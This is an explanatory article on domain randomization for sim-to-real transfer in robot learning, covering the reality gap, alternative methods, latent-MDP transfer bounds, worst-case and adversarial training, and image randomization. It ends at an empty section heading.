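# Environment Diversity, Domain Randomization and Sim-to-Real Transfer

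## What is domain randomization, and what problem does it address?

Domain randomization is a method for training robots and other agents in simulation so that what they learn also works outside it. Engineers randomize the simulator's friction, mass, lighting and other properties, usually choosing new values for each attempt at the task. They hope that a controller that copes with all these variations will also cope with the real machine, which matches none of them exactly. The method got its present name in 2017, and by 2026 it was an ordinary part of training walking robots.

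### Learning by trial and error

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used it to teach a robot arm with seven joints to push a puck to a chosen spot on a table. Their experiment illustrates the standard terms.

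The *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of 52 numbers that give the positions and speeds of the joints, the position of the gripper, and the position, orientation and motion of the puck. An *action* is the arm's next move, given as seven target angles, one per joint. After each action the arm receives a *reward* of 0 if the puck is close enough to the target and −1 otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt of fixed length, starting with the arm in its default pose and the puck at a random place on the table. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so it is highest when the arm gets the puck to the target early and leaves it there. The *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns the arm's observations into actions. Training adjusts the network until its average return stops rising.

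A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, puts the same ingredients into symbols. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s_t,a_t)$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The learner looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

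$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode and the expectation averages over starting positions and over any chance in the physics or in the policy itself. A real robot seldom has the full state. It has an *observation*, meaning whatever its cameras and joint sensors report, and the problem is then a partially observable MDP.

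### Why robots learn in simulation

For the arm, $P$ is the physics of metal, puck and table, and the learner discovers it only by acting. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) write in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that this usually takes hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could mean thousands of hours on a physical robot. Early in training the actions are close to random, and random motion can break the machine or hurt someone nearby. Even without reinforcement learning, collecting real experience is slow. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, cite a set of about 130,000 demonstrations that took 13 robots 17 months to record.

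A simulator removes most of these problems. It can run faster than real time and in thousands of copies at once, a fall damages no hardware, and the puck resets automatically. Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs both physics and learning on one graphics processor, is 100 to 1,000 times faster than pipelines that simulate on ordinary processors, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

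The simulator also provides access to the true state. Training requires checking at every step whether the puck has reached the target, and in simulation the program can look up the puck's coordinates. It can also look up the puck's exact friction. Peng and colleagues gave the true physical parameters to the network that evaluates actions during training, but withheld them from the policy, which would not have them on the real arm.

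### The reality gap

The simulator's $P$ is only an approximation. Roboticists use the term *reality gap* for the differences in physics, sensing and appearance between a simulator and the real system. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) stress that it is a collection of many smaller gaps. Most of these affect the pushing arm.

Some differences between simulation and reality are in the *dynamics*, the way bodies move. A simulated puck may have the wrong value for its mass or friction. The simulator may also leave out a mechanism, for example by treating links that bend slightly under load as rigid. *Contact* is the worst case. Real surfaces deform, stick, slip and separate, but simulators commonly reduce contact to a few points with a simplified friction law to save computation. Peng and colleagues note that friction can vary across the surface of a pushed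 object.

Simulated and real robots also differ in how they turn commands into motion. Most simulators treat *actuators* as ideal motors that deliver the requested torque instantly. Real motors lag, their gears have play, and they weaken as the battery voltage drops. The driver electronics alone add hundreds of microseconds of *delay*, and messages between the computer and the robot arrive late or get lost.

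The robot's sensory input also differs between simulation and reality. Simulated *sensors* often have random noise of constant size, whereas real errors depend on temperature, motion and the surface in view. Depth cameras, for example, lose readings on shiny objects. Rendered images also differ from photographs in *appearance* because fast renderers leave out lens flare, the distortions of a cheap camera, and much of the subtlety of real lighting.

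These errors do more harm than their size suggests, because the learner optimizes its policy for the simulator. If a flaw in the contact model lets the puck slide further than it should, a policy that exploits the flaw earns a higher return than one that doesn't. Mistakes also compound on the real robot, because a slightly wrong push leaves the puck in a position the policy rarely encountered in training, so the next push is likely to be worse.

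Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the loss of performance it causes. The distinction matters because nobody can build a perfect simulator, but a policy can still work if it tolerates the remaining differences between simulation and reality.

### Training on a distribution of simulators

Domain randomization goes after that tolerance directly. Let $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) stand for the list of adjustable parameters of the simulator: masses, friction coefficients, delays, colours. Let $J(\pi,\xi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the simulator with those settings. Ordinary training picks one best guess $\xi_0$ and maximizes $J(\pi,\xi_0)$. Domain randomization picks a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ and maximizes the average over it:

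$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\xi)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. This objective differs from the ordinary one only in the outer expectation, as Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*. In practice, the program draws a $\xi$, runs an episode, uses the result to improve the policy, and repeats. In the simplest version, it draws each parameter, such as the puck's friction or a joint's damping, from its own interval, called the *randomization range*.

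Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters in this way, including the mass of every link of the arm, the damping of every joint, the mass, friction and damping of the puck, the height of the table and the gains of the motor controller. Each parameter kept its value for a whole episode. Two other quantities, the sensor noise and the time between actions, changed at every step because they fluctuate from moment to moment on a real arm. Muratore and colleagues observe that drawing once per episode is common, although nobody has rigorously justified it. One practical reason for it is that resizing a body mid-episode can push it into its neighbours.

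The formula averages performance over $p(\xi)$, so a policy can score well while failing at some rare values of $\xi$. Some researchers therefore optimize for the worst cases instead, which makes the policy more cautious. The policy also doesn't receive $\xi$ as an input, so the arm must either push in a way that works for both light and heavy pucks or infer from the first nudge which kind it is pushing. Theorists call this kind of problem, in which a hidden world is drawn at the start, a latent MDP. The formula doesn't guarantee success on the real table. Tobin and colleagues proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that with enough variability in simulation, the real world may appear to the model as one more variation.

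Training can vary the images, the physics or the task, and each makes different demands on the learner. Changing the *images* leaves the right action unchanged. Tobin and colleagues varied the textures of the table, floor and robot, the number and position of the lamps, the placement of the camera and the clutter on the table. A puck needs the same push whatever the table looks like, so the network should learn to ignore such differences. Changing the *physics* can alter the right action, since a heavier puck needs a harder push, and ignoring the difference may reduce performance. Changing the *task* alters what counts as success. Peng and colleagues did this to a small extent by choosing a new target position for every episode and giving it to the policy as an extra input. Broader task variation gives the agent new goals, rules and layouts, in the hope that it will become competent at tasks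 not included in training.

### Other ways to cross the gap

Several other methods address the same gap, and they are easiest to tell apart by what the engineers would do with the pushing arm under each one.

With *system identification* they would measure it. They would weigh the puck, time how quickly the joints respond, and set the simulator's parameters to match, so that a single $\xi_0$ comes as close to reality as possible. This takes time on the real robot, and it cannot supply a mechanism that the simulator lacks. It also combines easily with randomization. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual order of work: calibrate the simulator first, then randomize around the calibrated values. How to divide effort between the two is a question of its own, which Rizvi and Tomar (2026) take up in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget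 Be Spent?*

*Domain adaptation* uses data from the real setting to reduce the mismatch between simulation and reality. The engineers might photograph the real table and train a second network to make simulated pictures of the puck look like those photographs, or train the policy to extract the same visual features from simulated and real images. GraspGAN, a grasping system of this kind cited by He and Xu, needed up to fifty times less real data to reach a given performance. Domain randomization in its pure form needs no real images.

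*Data augmentation* looks similar to randomization, but it alters the observation after the simulator has produced it, for example by cropping or recolouring the picture of the puck. Randomization changes the simulator itself, and *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) uses this difference to distinguish the two. Randomization can move a lamp and every shadow with it, or make the puck heavier, whereas editing the picture can't change how far the puck slides.

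*Fine-tuning on the real robot* continues training after the transfer. The arm would push real pucks for a while, and the policy would learn from the results. According to He and Xu, a grasping system whose training included randomized images succeeded in 70% of real grasps with no real training and in 91% after 5,000 real practice grasps. *FADA* (Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much lighter version, in which a humanoid robot moves for about two minutes under the new conditions and only the part of its controller that converts intended motion into motor commands is retrained.

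*Zero-shot transfer* means running a simulation-trained policy on the real system without further training. *Physical AI* warns that a "zero-shot" policy may still depend a good deal on real data, which engineers can use to set the simulator's parameters, rebuild the scene, or choose which of several trained policies to deploy.

### From noisy simulators to routine use

The idea is older than deep learning. In the early 1990s, some researchers evolved robot controllers by testing thousands of candidates and recombining the best, and they faced the same choice between slow real trials and untrustworthy simulated ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), using a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across.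 They evolved controllers in a simulator with no noise, with the noise level they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that level, then scored out of ten how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated behaviour. The average scores were 6.2, 8 and 6.8 respectively for avoiding obstacles, and 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4 for seeking a light. The scores were subjective, and each average covers only five runs. One controller evolved without noise circled the simulated arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, but the real robot's turns varied, so it ran into things. Another, evolved with doubled noise, relied on the extra noise to push it forward, so on the real robot it mostly jittered on the spot.

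Jakobi later made noise a design principle. *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998) describes a "minimal simulation", which models only the features of the world that the behaviour needs, and models them crudely. The designer varies these features from trial to trial so that controllers learn to tolerate the crudeness, and varies everything else so that no controller can rely on it. This is close to domain randomization. The paper's demonstration, an eight-legged robot that walked and avoided obstacles after 14 hours of simulated evolution, is weaker evidence for the principle than it might appear, because its simulator turned out to need no added variation. According to Muratore and colleagues, the main difference between the early work and recent methods is that the recent methods vary the simulator's parameters directly.

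Deep learning revived the approach. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) flew a real quadrotor indoors using a policy trained only on heavily randomized renderings. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues introduced the name "domain randomization" in their work on a detector that located real objects on a table, and later that year Peng and colleagues applied the method to the physics of the pushing arm. An earlier project, which Peng and colleagues credit, had already randomized physics for a real robot, varying friction and delay to teach it to pivot an object in its gripper.

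Xie and colleagues call domain randomization standard for humanoid walking and whole-body control. *Push the Limit* (2026), on teaching a full-scale humanoid to sprint, lists friction, actuator parameters, body mass and centre of mass under "standard domain randomization" without explaining the technique. Choosing what to vary still takes some trial and error on hardware. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that its humanoid's ankles moved too stiffly when first deployed, so the researchers added rough ground to the simulator to correct this. According to *Physical AI*, walking policies trained wholly in simulation now routinely transfer to real robots, while manipulation, where contact and vision both matter, typically still involves some real data.

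## Why can a policy trained on many inexact simulators work in reality?

No simulator used in training matches the real robot, but there are two explanations for why training on thousands of them can work better than training on the most accurate one. The policy may learn robust behaviour, a single way of acting that does tolerably well in every simulator and therefore probably in the real system too. For example, a walking robot might always lift its feet high. Or the policy may learn to adapt, by recognizing from the first moments of an episode which kind of simulator it is in and acting accordingly. For example, the robot might shorten its stride after slipping once.

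Adaptation requires a *policy with memory*, whose actions depend on past observations and actions as well as the present observation. Without memory, a robot that slipped a second ago has no record of the slip.

### Two worlds and three actions

A small example shows when each explanation applies. An episode has 100 steps and takes place in world A or world B with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 per step in world A and 0 in world B. Action *b* does the reverse. Action *c* gives 0.6 per step in both.

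| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always *c* | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Try *a* once, then keep it or switch to *b* | 100 | 99 | 99.5 |
| The same, when a wrong try ends the episode | 100 | 0 | 50 |

A policy without memory does best with *c*, even though *c* isn't the best action in either world. Mixing the actions at random doesn't help, since *a* and *b* each average only 0.5 per step. A policy with memory can try *a* once, see whether it gives a reward, and lose at most one step's reward.

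If a wrong try ends the episode, probing averages 50, and *c* is best again, with or without memory. Waiting doesn't help either, because *c* gives the same reward in both worlds, so the agent can't learn from it which world it is in.

The choice between robust and adaptive behaviour therefore depends on how good the compromise is and how much reward a test loses. To beat the probe, *c* must earn a reward of more than 0.995 per step if mistakes are harmless, but only more than 0.5 if they are fatal. Randomized images are the easiest case for robust behaviour, since a policy loses almost nothing by ignoring the colour of the table. Randomized physics often calls for adaptation, though the test may lose almost no reward, because the first push moves the puck and also reveals how heavy it is.

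### Randomization as a latent MDP

Chen, Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into theorems in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They model randomized training as a latent MDP, where each simulator is an MDP drawn from a set. The set has one MDP for each setting $\xi$ of the parameters, all with the same states, actions and rewards but different physics. The agent observes the full state, so only the identity of the simulator is hidden.

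For any policy $\pi$ and any setting $\xi$, the shortfall is the return that $\pi$ loses compared with the best policy for that setting:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi,\xi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\xi)-J(\pi,\xi).$$

If $\xi^*$ is the real system, $\mathrm{Gap}(\pi,\xi^*)$ is the *transfer gap*, which theory papers call the sim-to-real gap. This is a demanding measure because it compares $\pi$, which is trained entirely in simulation, with a policy designed with exact knowledge of the real physics.

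Chen and colleagues study the policy $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$, which has the highest average return over the set of simulators among all policies with memory. They assume that training finds this policy and that the real system is one of the simulators in the set, although nobody knows which. They also assume that mistakes are recoverable, meaning that for any two states in any simulator, some policy takes the agent from one to the other in at most $D$ steps on average. For example, $D$ is small for an arm that can always return to its starting pose, but no finite $D$ exists for a robot that can fall off a cliff.

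### How the loss grows with the length of the episode

The theorems concern how the transfer gap grows with the horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can be at most $H$. If the gap is proportional to $H$, the policy loses the same average amount per step however long the episode is, like *c* in the example, which loses 0.4 per step. If the gap grows more slowly than $H$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as $H$ increases.

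Suppose the set contains $M$ simulators and the agent can tell any two of them apart. Precisely, for each pair there is some state and action after which the two sets of next-state probabilities differ by at least $\delta$, adding up the absolute differences. Then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}},\xi^*)=O\!\left(\frac{D\,M^3\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". The horizon appears only inside logarithms, so the growth is *polylogarithmic*: an episode ten times as long adds little to the total loss. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, a paper mainly about ranges fitted to real data, tighten the growth from the cube of the logarithm to the logarithm itself.

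If some simulators are too similar to distinguish, the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}},\xi^*)=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right).$$

Ignoring the logarithmic factor, an episode four times as long now has about twice the total loss, so the loss per step still falls.

No method can improve on the square root in general. Chen and colleagues prove that for every policy with memory there is some set of $M$ simulators, and some choice of the real one, for which the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$. Suppose, for example, that an agent chooses among $M$ slot machines, one of which pays $\varepsilon$ more than the others, and that the better machine is different in each simulator. Detecting a margin of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt H$, the episode ends before the agent can be sure which machine is better, and losing $1/\sqrt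 H$ on most of $H$ pulls adds up to about $\sqrt H$. The lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on $H$, but not on $M$.

Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, so the set is infinite and the chance of drawing the exact real system is zero. The theorem for this case needs the region around the real system to be smooth: for simulators within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it, the return of $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ may change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Write $B_\varepsilon$ for that region and $p(B_\varepsilon)$ for the probability of drawing a simulator from it. Then

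$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}},\xi^*)=O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e\,H\log(H\mathcal N)}}{p(B_\varepsilon)}+L\varepsilon\right).$$

The symbols $d_e$ and $\mathcal N$ measure how complicated the set is. $\mathcal N$ is the number of representative models needed to approximate all the others closely, and $d_e$ (the eluder dimension) is roughly the largest number of experiences in a row that can each still be surprising. The denominator matters most in practice. The less often training visits simulators close to reality, the weaker the guarantee.

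### Identify, then act

Nobody can write down what $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ does, since it is defined only as the best policy on average. Chen and colleagues therefore compare it with a policy they can write down.

Suppose some explicit policy $\hat\pi$ has a shortfall of at most $C$ in every simulator. Its average shortfall is then at most $C$ too. Because $\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}$ has the highest average return, its average shortfall can't be larger. And because no shortfall is negative, the real system's share of the average can't exceed the whole:

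$$\frac1M\,\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}},\xi^*)\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{\xi}\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}},\xi)\;\le\;C .$$

So the transfer gap is at most $MC$. In the two-world example, the probing policy has $C=1$, which gives a bound of 2. With infinitely many simulators, the probability $p(B_\varepsilon)$ replaces $1/M$, so it appears in the denominator.

When the simulators are distinguishable, a good $\hat\pi$ can eliminate them one at a time. In each round, it picks two remaining candidates, finds the state and action where their predictions differ most, repeatedly tries that action in that state, and discards the candidate whose predictions fit the outcomes less well. After at most $M-1$ rounds, one candidate is left, and $\hat\pi$ follows the best policy for that candidate until the episode ends.

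The number of steps this procedure takes explains most of the formula. There are up to $M-1$ rounds, and each requires a number of visits that grows as $1/\delta^4$ times some logarithms. Each visit takes on the order of $MD$ steps, because the agent hasn't yet identified which simulator to follow and tries each one's fastest route in turn. Multiplying these gives $C$, which is proportional to $DM^2/\delta^4$ if we ignore the logarithms. The third factor of $M$ comes from the comparison argument.

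When some simulators are nearly identical, eliminating them until one is left could take forever. The explicit policy instead picks the remaining simulator that predicts the highest long-run reward, acts as if it were accurate, and drops it only when its predictions have drifted too far from what happens. Acting on a wrong simulator loses little reward as long as it keeps predicting well. This is a standard strategy for learning in an unknown environment, and its total loss grows as $\sqrt H$.

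The argument establishes only that the policy with the best average performance must do at least as well on average as an agent that runs a tournament. A trained network may not run a tournament or anything like one. The tournament also requires memory, because an agent that forgets its observations cannot eliminate any candidate.

### Two ways to lose in proportion to the horizon

Chen and colleagues also construct cases in which the guarantee fails. In one, which removes recoverability, the agent starts at a junction with $M$ doors. In world $i$, only door $i$ leads to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step. The other doors lead to places with no reward, and there is no way back. All the worlds look the same at the junction, so the agent can only guess. It guesses wrong with probability $1-1/M$ and then loses nearly the whole return. This is the fatal version of the two-world example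 without the safe action *c*.

The other construction keeps mistakes harmless and makes the real system rare. There are two actions. The ordinary one gives a reward of 0.5 in every world. The unusual one gives 1 in a single exceptional world and less than 0.25 in all the others. Suppose there are $4H+5$ worlds, where $H$ is the episode length, so an episode of 100 steps has 405. Testing the unusual action once loses more than 0.25 in each of the 404 other worlds, or more than 101 in total, and gains at most 50 in the exceptional one. The policy with the best average therefore never tests it. If reality is the exceptional world, that policy gets 0.5 less than it could on every step. This happens even though the policy has memory, mistakes are harmless, and the real system is in the set, because exploring for such a rare case lowers the average reward.

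### What wide ranges do to the bound

Wide randomization ranges also make near-real simulators rare. Suppose the simulator has five parameters drawn independently, far fewer than the 95 that Peng and colleagues randomized for their pushing arm. If a tenth of each range is close enough to reality to count as near-real, the probability of drawing a near-real simulator is $0.1^5=0.00001$, so the main term of the bound is 100,000 times what it would be if every draw were near-real. Even with all the other constants set to 1 and the logarithm ignored, $100{,}000\sqrt H$ is below the trivial limit $H$ only when an episode lasts more than ten billion steps, which is over six years at fifty actions a second.

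The formula is an upper bound, so it doesn't predict that the policy will fail. Widening the ranges loosens the bound without necessarily changing what the policy does. The comparison argument allows for a policy that does perfectly everywhere else and has its entire shortfall on the real system. Usually a policy that can push a lighter puck and a heavier one can also push one in between, but the argument doesn't take this into account. The bound still shows that including reality somewhere in the ranges doesn't by itself guarantee a good result, and the example with 405 worlds confirms this.

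### Hidden uncertainty from limited training

In a latent MDP the designer deliberately hides the simulator's identity, but a related kind of uncertainty arises even when nothing is hidden. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance, which identifies the enclosure unambiguously, or look through the windows one by one, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, reading the map is always better because the robot can learn those maps perfectly, so ordinary training never teaches it to look through the windows. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows is the better strategy.

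The map contains all the information, so the task is fully observed in the usual sense. But a limited set of training zoos leaves many ways of reading maps that fit everything the robot has seen. To the robot, each new zoo is a draw from a set of possible worlds, and it doesn't know which one it got. Ghosh and colleagues call this the *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable problem created by the agent's ignorance. If the set of possible worlds correctly reflects the uncertainty that remains after training, the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the one with the highest expected return in a new environment.

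One test of the idea is a guessing game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has up to 20 steps to name it, losing a point for each wrong answer. A standard algorithm trained on 10,000 pictures learned to repeat the same answer for each picture, because its first answer was always right in training. When it misidentified a new picture, it repeated the mistake until time ran out. Suppose a picture has a 0.8 probability of being a shirt and a 0.2 probability of being a coat. Always answering "shirt" loses 4 points on average, because it loses all 20 a fifth of the time. Trying "shirt" and then "coat" loses only 0.2 on average, but the agent must remember what it has already guessed. The best policy without memory guesses at random, choosing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, and loses 0.8 on average.

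Ghosh and colleagues give an example with a counterpart to action *c*. One action gives a reward of 1 in world A and −2 in world B, another does the reverse, and doing nothing gives 0. For a policy without memory, doing nothing is best, although it is not the best choice in either world. Training one expert per world and blending their actions would never produce it. An action that is best in most worlds can also be a poor choice. If an action gives a reward of 1 in 99% of worlds and −100 in the rest, its average reward is slightly below zero, so choosing at random between it and doing nothing is better than always taking it. This is an argument against training on a single best-guess simulator, even when the guess is very probably right.

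They tested this in practice on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. They trained four linked policies on overlapping subsets of 200 levels and penalized disagreement between them. The combined policy beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. When the standard algorithm trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, its performance on new levels fell below that of the untrained, random policy. The linked policies avoided that decline, although they only crudely approximate the best hidden-world policy.

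### Average case and worst case

The latent MDP and the epistemic POMDP both maximize average return, so they can favor a policy that fails in some worlds. If world A has probability 0.9 in the earlier two-world example without memory, always choosing *a* averages 90 and always choosing *c* still averages 60. Average-case training therefore picks *a*, even though it earns nothing in world B. Worst-case training picks *c* because it earns 60 in both worlds.

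Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, chose a point between the two. Their algorithm maximizes the average return over only the worst share $\epsilon$ of simulators:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\;\middle|\;J(\pi,\xi)\le Q_\epsilon(\pi)\right],$$

where $Q_\epsilon(\pi)$ is the return that a share $\epsilon$ of the simulators fall below. Finance uses the same quantity under the name conditional value at risk. Setting $\epsilon=1$ gives ordinary domain randomization, and shrinking $\epsilon$ towards 0 approaches the pure worst case. In practice the program draws many simulators, runs an episode in each, keeps the worst tenth (for $\epsilon=0.1$), and improves the policy on those alone. Training starts with $\epsilon=1$ for some iterations, since a policy that sees only its failures from the outset has trouble finding anything that works.

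The experiments used a simulated one-legged hopper. Policies trained with a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained with $\epsilon=0.1$ on masses spread around 6 succeeded at almost every mass tested, with almost no loss in performance at any of them. That policy had no memory, so hopping with an uncertain mass seems to be a task with a very good action *c*, and robust behaviour explains the result without any adaptation. However, the "real" hopper in these tests was another simulation.

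Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of parameters with an opponent. They reasoned that an error in the physics acts like an extra force. Unexpected friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion. So they trained a second network to push the robot where it hurts most, and rewarded it for the robot's losses. Training alternates between the two, aiming at

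$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\;R(\mu,\nu),$$

where $\mu$ is the robot's policy, $\nu$ the adversary's, and $R$ the robot's return. On four of five simulated tasks, the robot trained this way earned more on average than one trained normally, even with nobody pushing. On the easy fifth task, balancing a pole, the two methods did about equally well.

The adversary's strength needs careful tuning, because at zero the method reduces to ordinary training, and an adversary that is too strong makes the task impossible. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that most adversarial variants did poorly at driving, probably because the adversary had become too strong for the driver to recover. The variant that worked rewarded the adversary partly for cooperating. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality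 Curricula* (2023) notes that the worst-case solution is also hard to compute, because two networks trained on opposing objectives don't reliably converge.

Whether the extra caution is worth it depends on how serious a failure would be. *SPiDR* (2025) treats safety as a limit on accumulated cost and points out that meeting the limit on average across the simulators doesn't guarantee meeting it on the real machine. It therefore uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the real cost.

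### Continuous actions and partial observation

The theorems of Chen and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions and full observation of the state, but a robot has continuous joint angles and torques, and noisy sensors. The known extensions are more realistic in these respects, but they lose realism by covering only linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action plus random noise.

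Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, study linear systems whose state the controller sees only through noisy measurements. They object that the chance of uniformly drawing a near-real simulator from a high-dimensional continuous set is exponentially small. So they analyse worst-case training, which minimizes the largest shortfall over the set. Its transfer gap grows as $\sqrt H$, up to logarithms, and they prove that no policy can improve on this rate in general. The bound does not depend on $p(B_\varepsilon)$, the probability of drawing a near-real simulator. This is because if an explicit policy has a shortfall of at most $C$ everywhere in the set, then the policy with the smallest worst shortfall does too, including on the real system. They also show that a short stretch of recent history contains nearly all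 the useful information, which suggests that adaptation may not require a long memory. But they assume that training finds the worst-case optimum, and they leave open how to compute it efficiently.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines robust behaviour alone, using a fixed linear controller without memory. The engineer runs $N$ experiments on the real system, estimates its parameters, and then designs a controller to minimize the cost for the best estimate, the average cost over the plausible systems, or the worst cost among them. The excess cost falls in proportion to $1/N$ with all three methods. Averaging and designing for the best estimate both match the best rate any method can achieve, including its dependence on the system, up to a fixed numerical factor. The proven bound for worst-case design depends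 on the system less favourably, but that method can stabilize the system with a rougher estimate, so it does better when data are scarce. Averaging still rules out any controller that fails to stabilize even a small fraction of the plausible systems, because its average cost would be infinite.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a paper on balancing a pole, states that all known bounds on the transfer gap of domain randomization require a finite set of actions. The result of Fujinami and colleagues is a narrow exception that leaves nonlinear systems to future work. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proves that an algorithm converges to a good average-case controller, but it also leaves nonlinear systems to future work. Walking and grasping are nonlinear because contact switches forces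 on and off.

### Where real robots break the assumptions

Real robots violate nearly every condition of these theorems. The real system is seldom in the simulator set, because simulators usually leave out some of the physics. Many mistakes cannot be undone. A humanoid that falls may break, and a puck pushed off the table stays on the floor. The real dynamics also change during an episode as motors heat up and batteries drain, whereas a latent MDP has fixed dynamics within each episode. Hu and colleagues require a real system that settles down when left alone, which an upright humanoid does not do.

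The large constants are another obstacle. With ten simulators and $\delta=0.5$, the factor $M^3/\delta^4$ is already 16,000, before multiplying by $D$ and the logarithms. Many robot episodes are far shorter than that, so the guarantee would hold even if the policy lost everything. The theorems are more useful for identifying what helps (memory, recoverable mistakes, frequent practice near reality) than for predicting how a particular robot will perform.

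They also assume that training finds the exact optimum. A real network has limited memory and stops improving before it reaches that optimum, so it may choose action *c* in a task where probing would work better. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a given policy adapts, and researchers have measured signs of adaptation in a robot hand.

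## How does randomizing images prepare a robot for real cameras?

Image randomization addresses the visual difference between rendered images and photographs. During training, it repeatedly changes how the simulated scene looks while the correct answer stays the same, so the network can do well only by relying on features that the changes don't affect.

### Changing everything except the answer

Suppose a network has to locate a puck, and the simulator always draws a red puck on a grey table under one lamp. The network can score almost perfectly by averaging the positions of the red pixels. This shortcut fails on a real table, where the puck may look orange under a warm bulb and have a strip of red tape beside it. Training did nothing to discourage the shortcut, because it always worked in the simulator.

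Let $y$ be the puck's true position, $v$ the visual settings, and $g(y,v)$ the picture that the renderer makes from them. Training adjusts the network $f$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p(v)}\left[\lVert f(g(y,v))-y\rVert^2\right].$$

The program draws $v$ independently of $y$, so the puck's colour carries no information about its position. A network that relies on red to locate the puck makes large errors on most pictures, but the puck's outline and its place relative to the table and the robot still predict $y$.

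The object detector that Tobin and colleagues built in 2017 shows the procedure in full. For each training picture, their program does the following:

1. It places the target object on a simulated table, along with up to ten distractors of random number and shape.
2. It paints the objects, table, floor, background and robot with random textures. Each texture is a flat colour, a gradient between two colours, or a checker pattern.
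3. It chooses how many lamps there are, where they stand and what kind of highlights they produce.
4. It puts the camera somewhere in a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm around its approximate real position, turns it by up to 0.1 radians (about six degrees), and changes the field of view by up to 5%.
5. It renders the picture, adds random noise, and stores it with the target's exact coordinates, which the simulator knows.

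Each variation removes a different shortcut. With random textures, the network can't rely on colour, and with random lighting, it can't rely on shadows and highlights appearing in familiar places. Varying the camera position prevents it from matching each pixel to a fixed spot on the table, and also means engineers don't have to calibrate the real camera. Distractor objects prevent it from assuming that whatever is on the table is the target.

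Randomization discourages the network from relying on an image feature only if it varies that feature. If every rendering lacks lens blur, or the soft light that bounces between surfaces, the network may come to depend on their absence.

### The first tests on real cameras

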